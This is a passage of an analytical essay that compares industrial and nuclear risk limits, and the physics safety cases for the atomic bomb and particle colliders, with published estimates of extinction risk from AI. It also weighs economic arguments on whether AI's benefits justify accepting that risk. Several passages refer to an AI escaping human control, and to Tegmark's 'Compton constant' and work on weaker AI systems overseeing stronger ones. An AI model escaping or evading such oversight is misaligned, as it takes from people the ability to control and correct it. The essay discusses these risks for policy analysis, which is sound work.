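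OSHA then estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that the stricter limit would reduce this to about ten. It adopted the stricter limit in 1987. The remaining risk was still about ten times the one in a thousand that Stevens had used as an example of a significant risk, but the law requires OSHA to protect workers only as far as is feasible.

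### Where practice departs from the numbers

British regulators also accept a higher risk of death for workers. HSE sets their upper limit at one in 1,000 per year, ten times the limit for the public. Few industries come near the workers' limit. In 1999–2000, about one in 13,000 British workers in farming, forestry and related jobs died in accidents at work, and about one in 21,000 in construction. HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite" because it set them for the activities that are hardest to control.

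Regulators are stricter about new buildings than about existing ones. HSE advises planners against most new housing near a chemical plant if the risk of death there is above ten in a million per year, and does not object if the risk is below one in a million. People already living near a plant may face a higher risk than HSE would accept for new neighbours, because refusing permission for a house costs much less than rebuilding a factory.

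The province of Zuid-Holland makes a similar allowance for industrial sites that are already above its line. They can stay above it if they use the best available techniques, but the province tries to stop the risk from growing. If a company applies for a permit that would put it above the line, officials repeat the calculation without counting workers at neighbouring hazardous businesses. This can bring the calculated risk below the line without making anybody safer, although the company must then keep those businesses informed about the danger.

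If the risk is still too high, officials calculate it again with additional safety measures. If that isn't enough, the province's executive decides whether to accept the risk for the sake of benefits such as jobs or cleaner energy. The province says this last step has rarely, if ever, been necessary.

Cost can also excuse a company from reducing a risk. HSE's guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and suggested that companies might have to spend up to ten times the value of a safety measure's benefit. If the imaginary plant could save one life in a million years by storing less chlorine, the benefit would be worth £1.65 a year, and the company would not have to spend more than ten times that, or £16.50 a year. The Dutch line would call for the change, but the change would fail a British cost-benefit test if it cost more than that.

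Being below a limit doesn't always protect a company from regulators either. In the late 1990s, the average British resident had about a one in 1.5 million chance per year of dying from gas, through fire, explosion or carbon monoxide. HSE calls such a risk broadly acceptable, but it still took firm action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks on their gas heaters. The average understated the risk to tenants, many of them young, whose heaters nobody had checked.

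Some countries have no numerical limit for chemical plants. German regulators require plants to use state-of-the-art safety technology and recommend minimum distances from homes, but they set no maximum probability of a fatal accident. The United States has no general federal limit for chemical accidents, although it has one for aircraft equipment and targets for nuclear reactors. Koessler and colleagues list several alternatives to a numerical threshold, including use of the best available technology and the consent of the people at risk.

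### Several limits for one society

The figures are easier to compare as a yearly risk for one person. Aviation regulators assume that an airliner has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour. If every such failure killed everybody on board, someone who flies 20 hours a year would have a two-in-a-million chance of dying from one each year.

| Standard | Person at risk | Yearly risk |
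|---|---|---|
| British upper limit for workers | worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| British upper limit for the public | person with high exposure | 1 in 10,000 |
| American limit on aircraft failures | passenger flying 20 hours a year | about 1 in 500,000 |
| Top of the EPA's range | person with high exposure | about 1 in 700,000 (cancer) |
| Dutch limit for chemical plants | imaginary person always outdoors | 1 in a million |
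| American target for quick deaths near reactors | average person within a mile | about 1 in 2 million |
| Bottom of the EPA's range | person with high exposure | about 1 in 70 million (cancer) |

Four of these figures fall between one in 500,000 and one in 2 million, as does HSE's line between tolerable and broadly acceptable risk, one in a million. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the standards count different harms to different people. But it suggests that regulators in several industries want the added risk to an ordinary person to be around one in a million per year, even though Britain will tolerate up to 100 times more.

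Many of these standards, including the aviation limits, are stricter for worse outcomes. Several also give extra protection to people who can't easily get away. Dutch law has a special category for buildings such as hospitals and primary schools, and HSE applies different criteria to them. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds near schools, hospitals and prisons.

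Regulators disagree more about who must prove what and what should happen when a risk is too high. A Dutch official cannot approve a home inside the one-in-a-million contour, while an American reactor can keep running above its target. They disagree most about large disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the British line allows a probability 10,000 times higher than the Dutch one, so anyone who compares AI with "society's limit" has to specify the country and the limit.

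## The limit when everyone could die, and the size of the gap

No regulator has published a risk limit for an accident that could kill everyone on Earth. But physicists have had to consider such accidents, when they tested the atomic bomb and again when they built large particle colliders. Both times, somebody stated how much risk was acceptable.

### Igniting the atmosphere

While Manhattan Project scientists were designing the first atomic bomb, one of them, Edward Teller, suggested that it might ignite the atmosphere. The air would become so hot that nitrogen nuclei, which normally repel one another, would collide hard enough to fuse. Fusion releases energy, so each patch of air might heat the next until the reaction spread around the world.

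Like a fire, this reaction would go out if it lost heat faster than it produced it. Teller and his colleagues Konopinski and Marvin compared the two rates in a report dated 1946, a year after the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico. They deliberately overestimated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough. Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature they considered. The margin was narrowest at billions of degrees, where the losses were still 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature.

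The three authors admitted a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work. But 1.6 is a ratio between two flows of energy, and they never turned it into a probability of catastrophe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found nothing in their results from which anyone could derive one.

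The probability people usually quote comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, for a magazine in 1959. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reproduces her account. Compton told her that his limit was about a three in a million chance of destroying the Earth, above which he would have stopped, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

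Later writers have misreported the number. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give it as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives three in 100,000, ten times the original.

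Hans Bethe, who ran the project's theoretical division, rejected the estimate. He wrote in 1976 that ignition was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. Soon after the war, according to Time, he had told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". When Kent contacted him through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large.

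Compton never corrected Buck, although he lived for another three years and was still giving lectures in the month before he died. Kent infers that Compton probably did say it, and that he really considered three in a million to be about the limit. That seems right, so the story is reasonable evidence of how much danger one of the project's leaders would accept, though not of how dangerous Trinity was.

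Compton also had a strong reason to accept more risk than usual. He and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, worried that German scientists would build a bomb first, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Yet Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Evan Hubinger estimates at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade, which is about 33,000 times Compton's limit. Both figures are total probabilities, so they can be compared without converting them to yearly risks. Compton's view does not support a developer's claim that competition with China justifies a 10 percent risk.

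### Colliders and the fate of the Moon

In 1999, the year before the RHIC collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, the press reported fears that it might destroy the planet. The main concern was that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical speck of matter made partly of strange quarks, which ordinary atoms don't contain. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract atomic nuclei and turn them into more strange matter until it had converted the whole Earth.

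A committee of physicists, Busza and colleagues (1999), concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that theory alone was enough to rule this out. They also pointed to the Moon, which has survived billions of years of cosmic rays causing collisions like the ones planned at RHIC.

The physicists used this evidence to calculate an upper bound, the highest risk consistent with the Moon's survival. The true risk could be far lower, or zero. In their revised report, the bounds for RHIC's ten years of operation ranged from about one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. A second group, writing for the European laboratory CERN, used the rate at which stars explode to calculate a bound of two in 100 million, which they called "safe and stringent".

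Kent objected that two in 100 million is not a small risk when six billion people could die, because it amounts to 120 expected deaths. The risk to any one person is comparable to an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year, which few people worry about. But nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 bystanders, and Kent argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. By the same calculation, the committee's weakest bound allows 60,000 expected deaths. The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

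Kent won this argument. In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven committee had said that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The committee withdrew the remark after he criticised it, and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

Kent did propose a limit, starting from a British rule for radioactive waste that allows at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Extinction would kill roughly a billion times as many, so he made the limit a billion times stricter, at one in 10^15 (a million billion) per year. Counting the loss of future generations would tighten it to one in 10^22. Kent conceded that a full comparison of costs and benefits might show that these limits are too strict, but he doubted that a bound of 120 expected deaths could ever be acceptable for a physics experiment.

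### When the calculation may be wrong

Before the more powerful Large Hadron Collider opened, CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group found in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that microscopic black holes and strangelets presented "no conceivable danger". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a study of the black holes, spoke of a probability below one in 10^40 in a talk at Oxford.

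A calculation can only give the risk on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the calculated risk is tiny. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument holds, multiplied by the chance that it holds. The second is the risk if the argument fails, multiplied by the chance that it fails.

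Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so you give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, you put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand too. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the risk in the report, so almost all the danger comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

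The error rate may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of medical journals which suggested that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received close scrutiny. Physicists make serious mistakes as well. In 1954 designers from Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one kind of lithium. RHIC had been running for five years when two researchers found that its safety case had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence than it is, since nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected bound on the risk was still very low.

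NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle on each flight, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100 (Price 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). The crews died on two of the shuttle's 135 flights.

Scientists can reduce the problem by finding several independent arguments. The black hole study had three. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth long ago without destroying it. If they were stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to be wrong for anyone to be in danger. Ord and colleagues considered this far stronger than a single argument, but still wanted further analysis before the collider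 started.

Doubt has much less effect on a large estimate than on a small one. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a small chance of error might raise a 10 percent risk to 10.001 percent. Stronger doubt about an alarming estimate would normally lower it. So their formula is mainly a problem for a developer who hopes to prove that its AI has a one-in-100-million chance of killing everyone. Critics who quote Hubinger instead have to decide how far to discount his number for the chance that he is wrong.

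### Limits proposed for AI

Stuart Russell made the best-known proposal for an acceptable chance of extinction. In an interview with Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he started from a yearly meltdown risk of one in ten million, which he treated as acceptable, and argued that the limit for extinction has to be stricter, somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

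His starting point is stricter than any target American regulators use. It is a thousand times lower than the NRC's core damage target of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and 100 times lower than the industry's target for new designs.

If Russell had started from one in 10,000 and still made extinction ten to 100 times rarer than a meltdown, his limit would have been between one in 100,000 and one in a million. That factor is surprisingly small, because extinction would kill a million times as many people as even a meltdown that killed 8,000. A rule that counts every death equally would make extinction a million times rarer than a meltdown, or one in ten billion per year if the meltdown limit is one in 10,000. Russell's meltdown figure is too strict and his factor is too lenient, and the two errors largely cancel out.

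Russell's comparison with asteroids is a better argument for the same limit. He also made it in December 2025, in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. Kent puts the yearly chance of a ten-kilometre-wide asteroid hitting the Earth at one in 100 million, and the chance of one wiping out humanity at between one in 100 million and one in a billion, the same range as Russell's.

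Kent discusses this "asteroid test" because people at Brookhaven and CERN had considered using it to defend their colliders, but he doesn't find it convincing. He points out that everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, yet an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that nature kills many more. Asteroid impacts may also be avoidable, since engineers are working on ways to deflect asteroids. Kent accepts that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable.

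Russell's limit is more permissive than it sounds. With eight billion people alive, a one in 100 million chance per year of killing everyone amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. Kent thought a bound of two in 100 million over ten years was too high for RHIC, and that bound is five times stricter per year than Russell's limit.

Russell didn't give the probability behind "100,000 to a million times", but it can be worked out. Multiplying one in 100 million by 100,000 gives one in 1,000, and so does multiplying one in a billion by a million. He must have had in mind a yearly risk of about one in 1,000, or roughly 10 percent over a century. The factor of ten million that The New World reported would be correct only if a 10 percent risk fell entirely within a single year. If the same risk is spread over Hubinger's period of ten years, the gap is a factor of between one million and ten million.

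Huw Price, a philosopher who used to direct Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, suggests commercial aviation as a standard. Airlines have about one serious accident per ten million flights, and he calls that "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. He doesn't say what the AI equivalent of a flight would be. If it were the release of a frontier model, and the industry released 20 a year, the limit would be two in a million per year.

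Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, is far more permissive. AI Impacts quotes him as saying he might accept a risk as high as 2 percent if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. Hubinger's estimate is at least five times that figure.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has proposed a measurement instead of a limit. He wants AI companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, which he calls the Compton constant. His own estimate is 90 percent. He told The Guardian that it isn't enough for a company to say "we feel good about it", and that if several companies agreed on the number, governments would find the political will to regulate.

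Compton, for whom the constant is named, probably had no calculation behind his estimate, but he did have a limit. Tegmark's proposal still needs both a limit and a method of calculation. Physicists could compare how fast hot air gains and loses energy, but as AI Impacts notes, AI researchers have no agreed way to calculate the risk of extinction. In the paper that proposed the constant, Tegmark and his students measured how well weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in simplified games, and nobody knows how closely those games resemble the real problem. Even a perfect Compton constant would measure the risk of losing control of AI rather than the risk of deaths.

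### Ten percent as a yearly risk

To compare Hubinger's estimate with yearly limits, we can treat it as exactly 10 percent and assume the same risk, r, in each of the ten years. The chance of surviving all ten years is then (1 − r)^10. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives a yearly risk of about 1.05 percent.

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. An average yearly risk of 1.05 percent is higher than the average person's yearly chance of dying from all other causes, a little under 0.8 percent. It is 105 times Britain's upper limit for the public (one in 10,000), about 10,500 times the Dutch limit for chemical plants (one in a million), and about a million times the looser end of Russell's range.

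The gap is smaller when a 10 percent chance of extinction covers more years. The table shows how far that chance exceeds each limit for periods of different lengths.

| Period for the 10 percent | Average yearly risk | Times over 1 in 10,000 | Times over 1 in a million | Times over 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 10 years | 1.05% | 105 | 10,500 | 1.05 million |
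| 30 years | 0.35% | 35 | 3,500 | 350,000 |
| 100 years | 0.105% | 10.5 | 1,050 | 105,000 |
| 1,000 years | 0.0105% | 1.05 | 105 | 10,500 |

Some chief executives gave no period for their estimates. Those estimates would have to cover more than a thousand years to fall below even the loosest limit in the table.

Spreading the risk evenly over the decade is also a simplification, because Hubinger considers the present risk low. If nearly all of his 10 percent fell in the decade's last two years, the risk in each of those years would be about 5 percent, or 500 times Britain's upper limit. A regulator looking only at this year might find nothing wrong.

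Dario Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent is harder to convert into a risk for each person, because it covers catastrophes that most people might survive. Each person's risk is the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the share of people it kills. If he meant a 10 percent chance over ten years of an event that kills one person in ten, each person's risk would be about 0.1 percent per year, still ten times Britain's upper limit. It would fall below that limit only if the event killed fewer than about one person in 100.

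The gap depends much more on whose estimate you use. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. Over 78 years, that is about one in 2,600 per year, or four times Britain's upper limit. The median superforecaster put the chance at 0.38 percent, or about one in 20,000 per year, which is half of Britain's limit but nearly 50 times the Dutch limit. By the superforecasters' estimate, AI would fall in the band that British regulators call tolerable, where the ALARP duty applies.

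But limits on individual risk were never meant for an accident that kills everybody. Britain's upper limit protects the few people who live closest to a plant. If all eight billion people faced that one-in-10,000 risk every year, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000 a year, and no regulator would approve a factory with that toll. Under the Dutch limit, the expected number would be 8,000. These limits are therefore only a minimum standard for an activity that could kill everyone, which may be far too dangerous even if it meets them.

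### Extending the F-N lines to eight billion deaths

Limits on societal risk are meant to cover large accidents, so they could be extended to one that kills everyone. The British line, F = 0.01 / N, would allow an accident that kills eight billion people about once in 800 billion years. The Dutch line, F = 0.001 / N², would allow it about once in 6 × 10^22 years. Hubinger's average yearly risk is about eight billion times the British limit and 7 × 10^20 times the Dutch one.

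We can conclude very little from these enormous ratios. Regulators drew the lines for accidents at single industrial sites, with death tolls from about ten to perhaps a few thousand. Extending a line from 1,000 deaths to eight billion multiplies the death toll by eight million, and the result depends almost entirely on the slope, which nobody chose with extinction in mind. The British and Dutch lines differ by a factor of 10,000 at 1,000 deaths and by a factor of 80 billion at eight billion deaths.

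Natural risks also exceed both limits. The yearly risk of extinction from an asteroid is at least 800 times the extended British line. The Dutch line would allow one accident that killed everyone in several trillion times the age of the universe, and no test or calculation could show that a risk was that small. Ord and colleagues' formula adds to the difficulty, because the chance that even an excellent safety case contains a mistake is far greater than the risk the line allows.

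The lines also depend only on the number of deaths, so the last billion people matter no more than any other billion. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than a disaster with a few survivors, because it ends all future generations, would want a limit that drops sharply at the point where everyone dies.

Strict limits of this kind face an objection known as Pascal's mugging. If a tiny chance of an immense disaster is enough to forbid something, anyone could stop any project by inventing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Price takes the objection seriously but answers that it doesn't currently apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". That answer is fair for Hubinger's estimate, but it doesn't defend the extended Dutch line, under which even a one-in-a-billion-billion risk would be unacceptable.

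### How sure a sceptic has to be

Someone who distrusts Hubinger's 10 percent estimate might still give it a chance c of being right, and think that otherwise AI can't cause extinction at all. Their estimate of the average yearly risk is then c × 1.05 percent. Dividing each limit by 1.05 percent gives the largest c that keeps their estimate within that limit.

| Limit | Highest yearly risk | Expected deaths per year at the limit | Times exceeded by 1.05% | Largest chance that Hubinger is right |
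|---|---|---|---|---|
| British upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 105 | 1 in 105 |
| Dutch limit for chemical plants | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10,500 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Russell, looser end | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 1.05 million | 1 in 1.05 million |
| Russell, stricter end | 1 in a billion | 8 | 10.5 million | 1 in 10.5 million |
| British F-N line, extended | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 | 8 billion | 1 in 8 billion |
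| Kent, ignoring future lives | 1 in 10^15 | 0.000008 | 10 trillion | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Dutch F-N line, extended | 1 in 6 × 10^22 | about 10^−13 | 7 × 10^20 | 1 in 7 × 10^20 |

To put the risk below the British upper limit, you have to be slightly more than 99 percent sure that Hubinger is wrong. Some well-informed people are that sure, evidently including Yann LeCun, whose estimate is under 0.01 percent.

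The Dutch limit requires much more confidence. You would need to be able to side with the sceptics in 10,500 disputes like this one, in which some of the people building a technology say it could kill everyone, and be wrong at most once. Russell's looser limit would require the same record over a million disputes. Few people are that reliable about anything they can't look up, and the weaknesses in Hubinger's estimate, though serious, don't come close to justifying that much confidence.

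The table also favors the developers, because it counts no risk if Hubinger is wrong. Suppose instead that the superforecasters are right in that case, and the yearly risk is one in 20,000. The total would then pass the British upper limit if Hubinger had more than about a one-in-200 chance of being right. It would exceed the Dutch limit even if Hubinger were certainly wrong, because the superforecasters' estimate is already above that limit.

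## Whether the benefits of AI could justify a looser limit

Regulators can be strict about reactors because there are other ways to make electricity. If a country rejects a dangerous design, its people may pay a little more for power from gas, wind or a safer reactor. AI may have no such substitute. Its most optimistic developers expect it to cure most diseases, slow ageing and make everyone far richer, and a society that rejected it would go without those benefits.

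One argument for a looser limit is that a high risk can be worth taking when the alternative is worse. A surgeon may operate on a patient who has a ten percent chance of dying on the table if the patient would otherwise die soon, even though a chemical plant that dangerous would have to close. By the same reasoning, a ten percent chance of catastrophe from AI could be worth taking even if it is thousands of times over the limit for a chemical plant.

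Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) allows exceptions even for risks in its highest band, and ending cancer would be a fairly exceptional reason to grant one. But the benefits would have to be large enough to justify the particular risk, and economists have tried to estimate how large.

### How much risk extra wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a small chance each year of killing everyone. People choose how many years, T, to run it. Their chance of surviving is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk. If they survive, their consumption (spending on goods and services) will have grown from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), where g is the growth rate.

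Whether to run the AI for another year depends on how much people value being alive. Jones takes a year of life to be worth about $250,000 to an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years' consumption, a ratio he calls v. A 1 percent risk of death is then as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, and growth of 10 percent more than makes up for it. It pays to continue as long as

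δ × v < g

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent and people should switch the AI off at once. If the risk is 1 percent, they should keep it running until v reaches ten, which will eventually happen because people have more to lose as they get richer.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich they already are. If γ is 2 or more, the value of extra consumption falls so quickly that well-being approaches a ceiling. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, Jones gets these results:

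| γ | Years to run the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If γ is 1, people should accept up to a one-in-three chance of extinction for the chance to be 55 times richer. If γ is 2, they should accept no more than 4 percent. The limit is lower because well-being has a ceiling when γ is 2. By Jones's numbers, an average American then gets six units of well-being a year, and someone with infinite wealth would get seven. That would make a year of life only a sixth better, which is too little to justify a large risk of extinction.

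### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent to illustrate his model. In a second version, he calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction that people should accept in return for AI's benefits. He assumes that without AI, the economy grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, either the economy grows by 10 percent a year or everyone becomes infinitely rich at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise the average lifespan to 200 years.

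| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Jones prefers a γ above 1, as many economists do. At 1 or below, infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain extinction, an implication he finds unappealing. With γ at 2 or 3, no amount of money justifies a risk as high as Evan Hubinger's estimate of ten percent.

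Longer lives could justify a looser limit, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra possessions do, and years of life are also what extinction would take away. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year and assumes a 1 percent yearly chance of dying, which makes a lifetime worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of present well-being. Halving the death rate to 0.5 percent raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. With a one-in-four chance of losing everything, those 67 years are worth 50 on average, so longer lives would justify a risk of about 25 percent even if nobody got any richer.

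The economic case for taking a ten percent risk therefore depends mostly on medicine. But some of the medical advances might come from specialised AI that could not take over the world. If a program that only designs drugs could double the human lifespan, the case for the more dangerous kind of AI would depend on wealth alone, which would not justify the risk in Jones's model.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

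American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, which means that a typical person would give up about $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the same value to a 1 percent chance of extinction. Avoiding that risk would be worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year.

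How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his main example, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For 340 million Americans, that reduction of a third of a percentage point would save about 1.1 million expected lives.

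Jones doesn't know the true values, so he ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. For the United States, 8.1 percent would be roughly $2.3 trillion a year. Analysts expected American companies to invest more than $600 billion in AI in 2026 (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*), so the safety spending would be nearly four times that amount.

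Nobody knows whether spending a trillion dollars would make AI much safer, and Jones's figures for this are guesses. But his reasoning resembles the ALARP rule in that, even if AI's benefits justified a looser limit, a developer would still have to spend heavily to reduce the risk as far below that limit as it reasonably could.

### Surgery now or surgery later

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make human extinction a serious academic subject, argues for accepting a large risk of it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during an operation but will certainly die without one.

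He considers only the interests of people who are alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The gamble is worth taking, by this measure, at any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest worthwhile risk would be 33 percent.

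The 97 percent figure depends on valuing a 1,400-year life 35 times as much as a 40-year one. For someone who values it k times as much, the highest risk worth taking is 1 − 1/k. That is 50 percent if the long life is worth twice as much, and 9 percent if it is worth a tenth more. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he also tries models in which extra years gradually lose value. These models favour somewhat more caution, but he assumes that the value falls fairly slowly.

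Developers could also delay launch while safety research lowers the risk, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent today and research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would lower the risk by one percentage point. But in Bostrom's basic model, the average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and missing the benefits, so it is better to launch at once. If research halved the risk every year, his formula would favour a delay of about 19 months, by which time the risk would be 3.4 percent.

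The one-in-40 annual chance of dying is too high for a short delay. It would mean 200 million deaths a year, but 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Bostrom chose a constant death rate that matches the 40 years people have left on average, but most people are fairly young and will not die for decades. The actual death rate is about 0.8 percent a year, so waiting a year adds less risk of death than the one percentage point of catastrophe risk it removes. With that correction, the best delay in the first example rises from zero to roughly four years.

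Based on his more detailed models, Bostrom also advises developing superintelligence quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for some months or a few years before fully releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest once a superintelligent system exists and researchers can test it. A company that relied on this argument would have to stop just when its product was ready to sell, and be willing to keep it off the market if the tests went badly.

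### When future generations count

Bostrom left future generations out of the paper and may study them later. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises this choice and says Bostrom must take responsibility for it. Many people alive today care what happens after they die, so even a calculation limited to their interests shouldn't assume they care only about their own well-being.

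Bostrom's earlier work showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for the sake of future people if it made extinction less likely. If humanity could otherwise last for a million years, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 10,000 years of human history on average. A century's delay would be small by comparison, although everyone alive today might die before the cure for ageing arrived.

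Jones found that if AI makes people richer but doesn't extend their lives, the acceptable risk falls to zero as future people come to count as much as present ones. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. That figure is partly due to population growth, since he keeps the birth rate constant while fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

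These high figures come from comparing using AI now with never using it. If people could develop the same medicine a hundred years later and much more safely, nearly all future generations would still live longer, and only those who died during the delay would not benefit.

People who care about future generations could still accept some risk from AI, because humanity could also die out while waiting to deploy it, perhaps from an engineered virus. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk, which is worrying if they decide when to launch.

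Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that concern for the distant future could also require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which no democratic government could impose. They think governments should rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which in their view already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. A government therefore doesn't have to decide how much future generations matter before it asks AI developers to be more careful.

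### A taxi at an opening bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in a taxi with two members of your family when a bridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to release OpenAI's GPT-5.

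Häggström concedes three differences between the taxi driver's case and Altman's. The taxi's risk is known, while nobody has a reliable estimate of an AI model's risk. The stakes are far higher with AI, which could do much more good than saving five minutes but could also kill eight billion people instead of four. Only the driver asks permission. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver.

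The difference in stakes doesn't clearly favour restraint. For somebody with 40 years to live, a 1 percent chance of death shortens life by an average of 146 days, about 42,000 times the five minutes saved. The jump is clearly not worth that risk, but a cure for ageing might be. The taxi is a fair comparison for one more release of a useful chatbot, but not for the kind of superintelligence that Bostrom has in mind.

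A developer can't justify its risk by comparing a world with AI to a world without it if society could have the same AI later and more safely. The bridge example is a closer comparison if one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is on the other side. Jumping might then be reasonable if there were no other way across. But if there were another bridge ten minutes away, the driver would have to compare the jump with the detour.

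Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best for as long as it lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* and, after correcting an error in the code, found cases in which a pause was the best choice. Dario Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, even Bostrom's basic model favours a delay.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For example, governments might exempt military projects, companies might move the work to countries with weaker rules, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He also doubts that anyone could control the timing precisely. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't make a 10 percent risk acceptable.

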